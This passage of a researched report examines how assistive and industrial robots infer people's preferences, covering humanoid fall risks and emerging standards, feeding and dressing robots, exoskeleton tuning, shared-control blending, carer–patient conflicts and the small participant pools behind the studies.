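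The records probably couldn't show whether a robot caused an accident because it misread a worker's preferences. The US researchers found robot-related deaths by searching for keywords, so they would have missed any report that didn't use those words. An investigator would need the robot's estimate of the worker's preferences just before the accident, the pushes or instructions that estimate was based on, and a record of whether the safety controller intervened. If the worker survived, the investigator would also have to ask how they had wanted the robot to move.

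The records support part of the engineer's reply. Moving machines commonly injure people by trapping or striking them, and separation and force limits address those injuries. A factory would be making a serious mistake if it dropped these limits because its robots had become good at reading people.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

The separation formula treats a stopped robot as safe. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Suppose a humanoid 1.75 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms stops 1.02 metres from a person, the distance calculated earlier, and then loses power. It can still fall on them. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases roughly 570 joules, more than ten times the energy of the dropped casting.

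Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem with Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid. An earlier version had a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power.

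A controlled stop is a large improvement, but it needs working motors and a charged battery, and a person may walk closer before the robot has stopped. A designer could add the robot's height to the separation distance, but a robot that had to stay nearly three metres from people would be of little use at a shared workbench.

IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, concludes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. BSI identifies the resulting gap between standards: ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industry.

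ISO is writing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In the most recent listing, it was at the committee-draft stage, with experts still commenting on an early version. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. The draft covers only the robot itself, and only in workplaces closed to the public. A second part will cover putting such robots to use.

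### Humanoids sold as safe to stand beside

Companies aren't waiting for the standard. On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled the Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without the barriers its earlier models needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting also helps with the falling problem, since a robot that is already low has less far to fall.

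The claim rests mainly on Agility's own design and testing. The company calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. That goal doesn't cover a robot that hands someone a part or steadies a panel while they fasten it, and preferences about force and position matter most in tasks like these.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but the earlier models worked behind barriers. Although those hours are good evidence that the robots can do warehouse work, they are weak evidence about what happens when someone walks up to one. According to Automation World, the safety controller on an earlier Digit met performance level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rating applies to the safety functions that engineers have specified and doesn't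 establish that a robot has correctly inferred what a worker wants.

The Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, probably before the standard is finished. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes additional protection from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately. Agility's planned system can also use sensors elsewhere in the building, which could help when a shelf hides a person from the robot.

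*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics and 1X are also taking large advance orders for humanoids to work alongside people. In it, Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data for AI, argues that if a robot has to fall back on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decision-making. Cass has a commercial interest in better training data, but the point is fair, because a robot that constantly relies on its safety layer is still making bad decisions, and some of them will involve hazards that the layer doesn't cover.

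Most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* dealt with physical problems such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with standards or people's trust.

China may be the first to adopt binding rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft plan that covers testing, safety and ethics. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry would soon consult on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The proposed ethics standard would require a humanoid to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, rather than infer that the user wants it.

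## Robots that feed, dress, support or share control with a person

A robot that feeds or dresses someone has to touch them, so it has to infer what kind of touch they accept (how fast, how hard, when and from which side) rather than how much room they want.

People differ widely in how fast a robot should feed them. In *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm fed 13 people with severe mobility limitations. One found it "a little bit too fast" and another "too slow". *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports 46 types of request from interviews with 21 people who need help with eating. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until it was almost at their head. Another had to eat slowly because of a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for breathing.

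A person's wishes also change over time. One of the 13 might want the fork brought all the way into their mouth on days when their neck hurt, but lean forward for it on other days. Someone interviewed for *FEAST* pointed out that the robot would need updating as their disease progressed. A preference that the robot learned correctly can therefore be out of date a month later.

### Feeding: when, how deep and from which side

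If food arrives while someone is still chewing, they may choke. If they have just turned to talk to a friend, the fork may hit their cheek. Many research robots wait for an open mouth, but people also open their mouths to speak. One user of FEAST, a feeding system developed from interviews, created a new signal, holding their mouth open for longer, because just opening it would have brought food in the middle of a conversation.

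Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, estimate the right moment from a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat. These pick up chewing, talking and head movements. The software predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite, and the robot follows a simple rule:

move if predicted time ≤ τ, otherwise stop

The user sets a threshold, τ (tau), between 4 seconds (most cautious) and 8 seconds (most assertive). If the software predicts a bite in 6 seconds, the robot advances if the user chose 8 and waits if the user chose 4. When the researchers tested the system in the homes of two people with motor impairments, one chose the most cautious setting and the other the most assertive.

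The predictions were rough, off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 for a method that always guessed the average time. But 15 people without impairments, who each ate alone and in company, called the timing appropriate in 28 of 30 cases. They said the same in 26 cases for a robot that waited for an open mouth and in 21 for one that fed them every 45 seconds. The timing probably worked despite the poor predictions because the robot kept making new ones and could stop at any point on the way. One person still felt the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

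Some people had the opposite problem: the robot stopped when they opened their mouths for the approaching food. For the home tests, the researchers made the robot complete its movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the stalling, but turning away or starting to talk no longer stops the fork over the last 5 centimetres, where a sudden cough matters most. The user can still press an emergency stop button if they can reach it in time.

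Nine of the 13 people in *Feel the Bite* couldn't lean forward, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. One of the 13 could bite only with the left molars and might gag if a utensil pressed on the tongue. Another worried beforehand that the fork would go too deep, but it didn't.

Once the fork is at the mouth, the robot has to work out what each contact means. The person may have bumped the fork by accident, pushed it with their tongue, had a muscle spasm or bitten down. A tongue push shows where the person wants the food, so the robot should remember it for the next bite. A spasm may move the fork in the same direction without expressing any preference. A robot that mistakes a spasm for a tongue push could learn to put food where the person can't chew it.

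Jenamani and colleagues trained software to tell these contacts apart using 3,072 examples from six people without mobility limitations. They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which falls with missed contacts and wrong labels and is 1 for perfect performance. The software scored 0.87 on people it hadn't learned from, but 0.72 in a less controlled test. About ten examples of each contact from the person being fed raised the lower score to 0.77, so the software still made many mistakes. The 13 care recipients nevertheless rated the complete system as safe and comfortable.

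The angle of the food matters too. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) describes a planner that weighs comfort against efficiency when choosing a path into the mouth. People significantly preferred its paths to a fixed approach. But the planner treats the mouth as a rigid tube, and all six users were non-disabled, so the study can't show how well it would work for someone whose jaw clenches or barely opens. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) reports a test with 11 people and eight foods. It divides the movement into entry and exit, and the robot starts to withdraw the fork when it detects a bite. If it detects the bite late, the fork stays in the mouth longer than the person wants.

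FEAST's fork holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the fork's tip in the person's mouth. This protects them from a hard push regardless of what the robot has inferred, but not from food that comes too soon.

### Dressing an arm the robot can't see

As a robot pulls a sleeve up someone's arm, the fabric hides the elbow from the robot's cameras. Li had a robot estimate the elbow's position from the force on its gripper. Tight fabric probably means the arm is lagging behind the opening of the sleeve, and slack fabric means the arm is following. The robot calculates a box that should contain the elbow and makes the box larger when the evidence is poor.

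Li tested this on recordings of 40 dressing movements. The box contained the elbow 88 per cent of the time when the arm started bent, 97 per cent when it started low and 92 per cent when it started straight. With a straight start, the elbow was therefore outside the box about one time in 12. The closest rival method contained it 83 to 94 per cent of the time, with boxes about twice as wide. Li describes the boxes as roughly 9 centimetres along each side but calls that figure a radius in the detailed results, which would double the width.

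Tight fabric can also mean that the person is resisting because their shoulder hurts or won't go any further. A robot that assumes the arm is just lagging behind may keep pulling. A sideways pull of 50 newtons on the cuff, half a metre from the shoulder, puts a torque of 25 newton-metres on the joint. That is roughly twice what it takes to hold an arm straight out, even though the force is well below the industrial limit for squeezing a hand. A healthy shoulder would withstand this, but a stiff or partly paralysed one might not. The robot needs limits for this person's joints, and a physiotherapist is likely to know them better than the robot can infer them from a few tugs on a sleeve.

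When contact was banned, Li's robot often froze while it waited for better information about how the arm would move, because a gripper that holds a narrow armhole has to stay close to the arm. Li therefore counted a movement as safe if it avoided contact or if any contact would have a low impact. With this rule the robot finished in 25 seconds, 78 per cent faster than with the ban. In the runs that Li plotted, the new rule saved a lot of time when the clothing was tight enough to keep the gripper within 8 or 8.5 centimetres of the arm, but very little when the limit was 9.

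Li's planner models an arm that doesn't bend and a shoulder that doesn't move. Its impact limit applies to knocks, which depend on speed, so the planner would allow a slow pull that takes a stiff joint past its range.

### Exoskeletons: what the wearer wants and what saves energy

An exoskeleton is a wearable robot that adds force to the wearer's own movements, for example by pushing at the ankle with each step. Engineers have often tuned these devices by trying different settings and keeping the one with which the wearer uses the least energy. Others ask the wearer to try two settings and choose one. Park and Collins (2026) argue in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that both methods have a weakness, because the wearer may not want to save energy at that moment, and a list of choices doesn't explain why the wearer made them.

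These two invented settings show how the methods can disagree:

| Setting | Energy saved | Steadiness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push | 20% | 0.4 |
| Mild push | 12% | 0.9 |

An exoskeleton tuned to save the wearer's energy would push strongly, but a wearer who is afraid of falling would choose a mild push. If the software measures only energy, it can only infer from that choice that the wearer likes to work harder. It might then reduce its help further, until the wearer tires and stumbles. This is another case of the missing-feature problem, but here the missing feature is a physical risk to the wearer, that of falling.

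It is an open question how often, in practice, the setting a wearer prefers differs from the one that minimizes their energy use. Park and Collins consider it largely unknown which outcomes people care about, or how this varies between people and situations. Their method uses two models to find out. One predicts how a setting will affect outcomes such as the wearer's energy use, and the other infers from the wearer's choices how much they value each outcome. The software then picks the next setting to try according to how much it would improve both models.

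They tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each, and counted how many comparisons the software needed to predict preferences with 10 per cent error. They assumed a real person would need two minutes for each comparison.

| How the software chose settings to try | Comparisons | Time for a real person |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By what it would learn about preferences alone | 563 | 18.8 hours |
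| By what it would learn about both | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Nearly 14 hours of trying settings is too much for most people, especially someone who needs help to walk. When the test included only pairs that differed more clearly, about 50 comparisons were enough, which would take an hour and forty minutes. Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins therefore recommend that researchers keep any outcome that might plausibly matter.

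Wearers also adapt. Park and Collins cite an experiment in which people and an exoskeleton took about 330 minutes to settle into a stable way of moving together. A wearer's preferences in the first hour may only reflect how unfamiliar the device is. The method gives recent trials more weight when it predicts a setting's effects, which helped it to track simulated users whose bodies adapted. But nobody has yet used it on real wearers, who, unlike simulated ones, could fall if the exoskeleton pushed at the wrong time.

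### Sharing the controls

A joystick can move a robot arm in only a few directions at a time, so the user has to keep switching between modes to reach, turn and grip. In shared control, the robot guesses what the person is reaching for and helps. A common rule blends the two commands:

u = (1 − a)·u_person + a·u_robot

Here u is the velocity the arm follows, u_person is the velocity the person commands with the joystick, and u_robot is the velocity that would take the arm towards the robot's guess. The robot's share of control, a, runs from 0 to 1, and designers often make it rise with the robot's confidence.

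Suppose someone has a glass of water on their left and a bowl of hot soup on their right. They usually start with the soup, so the robot is 90 per cent sure that they want it now and sets a to 0.9. In fact they want the water, and push the joystick fully to the left, which commands 10 centimetres per second. The robot's own command is 10 centimetres per second to the right. Counting right as positive, the arm's velocity is:

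u = 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The person is pushing left as hard as the joystick allows, and the arm moves right at 8 centimetres per second.

The person's joystick movements are also evidence of their goal, so the robot should soon revise its estimate. How soon depends on how closely it expects those movements to match the goal. Suppose it updates its estimate twice a second and always sets a to the probability of the goal it considers most likely.

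| How the robot models the joystick | Chance of a left push if they want water | Chance if they want soup | Time until the arm turns left | Distance moved towards the soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly precise | 80% | 20% | 1 second | 6 cm |
| Very noisy | 55% | 45% | 5.5 seconds | 27 cm |

After moving 27 centimetres, the gripper could have knocked the soup into the person's lap. A designer might deliberately choose the noisy model for someone with a tremor, and that person would have to push against a wrong guess for longest. Weakness also makes the robot harder to override. When both commands are equally fast, the robot's command prevails if its weight, a, is above a half, but if the person can push the joystick only halfway, it prevails if a is above a third.

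A wheelchair with the same rule could carry its user into a door frame on the way to a room they didn't want to enter. Like a factory robot's safety controller, its brakes should work separately from the system that predicts where the user is going, so that the wheelchair stops at the top of a staircase regardless of the prediction.

People resist robots that pursue a different goal from theirs. In one part of *Feel the Bite*, 14 people without mobility limitations used their tongues to push a fork from the centre of their mouths to the right. They found this harder when the robot kept steering towards its own target than when it yielded, and the force sensor confirmed the difference. When they then imitated a spasm, the robot that kept to its target reached a significantly higher peak force than the ones that yielded. The researchers told the robot which kind of contact was coming, so a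 robot that had to infer this could perform worse. Some people resist before anything has gone wrong, like those in Lin and colleagues' experiment who braced against the robot's handle.

A robot may get an earlier warning from the person's gaze. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, recorded people's gaze and joystick movements while they shared control of an arm with a robot. In one recurring pattern, which Newman calls correction, people glanced repeatedly between different parts of the scene while the arm was moving. A robot might treat this pattern as a sign of disagreement and reduce its share of control until the person settles, but this approach would need testing because people also look around for other reasons.

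People have different preferences about how much help they want from a robot. One person in the *FEAST* interviews wanted the robot to choose more of the bites during social meals. Another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen would make them feel they were no longer in control.

### People who can't easily speak or move

*Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), a paper on robots that feed people during group meals, notes that people with mobility limitations move in different ways. A robot trained on how most people lean or turn before a bite may get no such signal from someone who can barely move their neck.

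Timing can mislead a robot as well. Li proposes that robots should use how quickly people choose between two options, because a quick choice usually indicates a strong preference. In the psychological model behind this idea:

strength of preference ∝ average choice / average decision time

One way to estimate the strength of a person's preference is to score each choice as 1 for the first option or −1 for the second, then divide the average score by the average decision time. If two people always choose slow dressing over fast, one after half a second and the other after two seconds, the first person's estimated preference is four times as strong. In simulations based on people's choices of food, using decision times as well as choices cut mistakes in identifying the favourite option by up to 55 per cent.

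But the second person may have decided just as quickly and then needed another second and a half to reach the switch. The robot would then underestimate how much they dislike fast dressing, and might dress them too fast to save time. Li's model subtracts a fixed delay for everything except the decision, which would solve the problem if the delay were constant, but it grows for someone whose movements slow down as they tire.

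It helps to let users create their own signals. FEAST users can record a few examples of a gesture they are able to make, and a language model writes software to detect it. One user controls the screen with a dot on their nose that a camera tracks. FEAST also sensibly treats silence as permission only for the harmless step of picking up food. If the user presses nothing for ten seconds, the robot picks up the next piece, but by default it waits for them to open their mouth before the riskier step of bringing the food to it.

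### When the patient, the carer and the clinician disagree

Newman defines an assistive robot as one that chooses its own actions but takes its goal from the person it assists. When someone with a spinal injury uses a robot to eat with friends in a restaurant, the user decides what to eat, and the robot only has to avoid hitting the friends. Whose goal the robot should follow is less clear when it also has to serve a doctor or carer, whose goals, Newman notes, may conflict with the patient's.

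Carers can unintentionally influence what a robot learns. Suppose a resident of a care home wants 20 seconds between bites, but a carer with other people to feed presses the button for the next bite after 8. If the carer makes three of every four presses and the robot averages all the waiting times, it settles on 11 seconds, and the resident gets food almost twice as fast as they want. The robot should at least record who gave each command and learn the resident's preferences only from the resident.

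That isn't always possible, since some people depend on others to speak for them. For one woman with severe motor impairments, *Feel the Bite* quotes feedback from her parents, who reported that she "had fun with it". They may well have been right, but a parent can more easily see that someone is enjoying a meal than that the fork is pressing on their tongue.

A clinician's advice can conflict with a preference the robot has read correctly. For example, the person with the tracheostomy might be hungry and ask for faster bites. FEAST's design suggests one way to handle this. A language model turns each request into changes to named settings, and the software rejects any value outside a permitted range. The model can add only three kinds of new step, which are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from a position the developers have tested. The developers chose FEAST's ranges, but a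 clinician could narrow them for one patient, who would then choose freely within them.

Such a limit is easy to justify if the patient agrees to it. But if a competent adult understands the risk and still wants to eat faster, a robot that keeps to the limit is enforcing someone else's decision. A human carer might have discussed that decision with them first. FEAST notifies the user when it rejects a change, and it could reasonably also name the person who set the limit. The same conflict can arise with an exoskeleton when a patient wants more help and a physiotherapist wants the patient to use their own muscles.

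Human carers misread people too. One of the two people who tried the wearable sensors at home said some carers don't pay attention and offer food while she is chewing or talking. She thought the robot's timing was "way better". A feeding robot that sometimes gets the timing wrong may still be an improvement for someone whose carers do so more often.

### Who took part in the studies

Many of these studies relied on people who didn't need the help. Padmanabha and colleagues strapped volunteers into a wheelchair to simulate severe impairments, and Jenamani and colleagues had an occupational therapist teach their volunteers to imitate spasms.

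| Study | People without impairments | People who need the help |
|---|---|---|
| *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* | 6 | None |
| Padmanabha and colleagues | 14 to train the software, 15 to test it | 2 |
| Jenamani and colleagues (*Feel the Bite*) | 6 to train the contact software, 15 and 14 to test parts of the system | 13 |
| Jenamani and colleagues (*FEAST*) | 1 occupational therapist | 21 interviewed, 2 of whom used it at home |
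| Park and Collins | None (30 simulated users) | None |

A person imitating a spasm does so on cue and can stop if the fork hurts. The two people who used FEAST at home had helped design it and co-wrote the paper, so they understood the robot far better than a new owner would.

The study with the most real users tested Obi3, a commercial feeding robot. In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, Fairman (2026) reports that 15 people with severe arm impairments tried it for a week, along with 14 carers and 13 health professionals. All 15 became better at feeding themselves, and there were no injuries or malfunctions. The manufacturer ran the study and used its own unvalidated scale to measure the improvement.

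Each user ate at least five meals with the robot, for a total of at least 75. If the true risk of an injury were 1 per cent per meal, there would still be about a 47 per cent chance of no injuries in 75 meals. The result is also weak evidence about misread preferences, because Obi leaves most of the decisions to the user, who presses a switch to bring the food to a preset position. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists limited adaptability among the remaining barriers for feeding robots, although tests outside the laboratory have gone well for safety and comfort. More adaptable robots will have to interpret more of the user's preferences, which will give them more chances to misread one.

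The Obi3 study excluded people who couldn't give informed consent or whose cognitive impairments would have prevented them from taking part meaningfully. Its results therefore don't show how safe the robot would be for someone with advanced dementia, who may need feeding at every meal and be unable to explain that the spoon is coming too fast.
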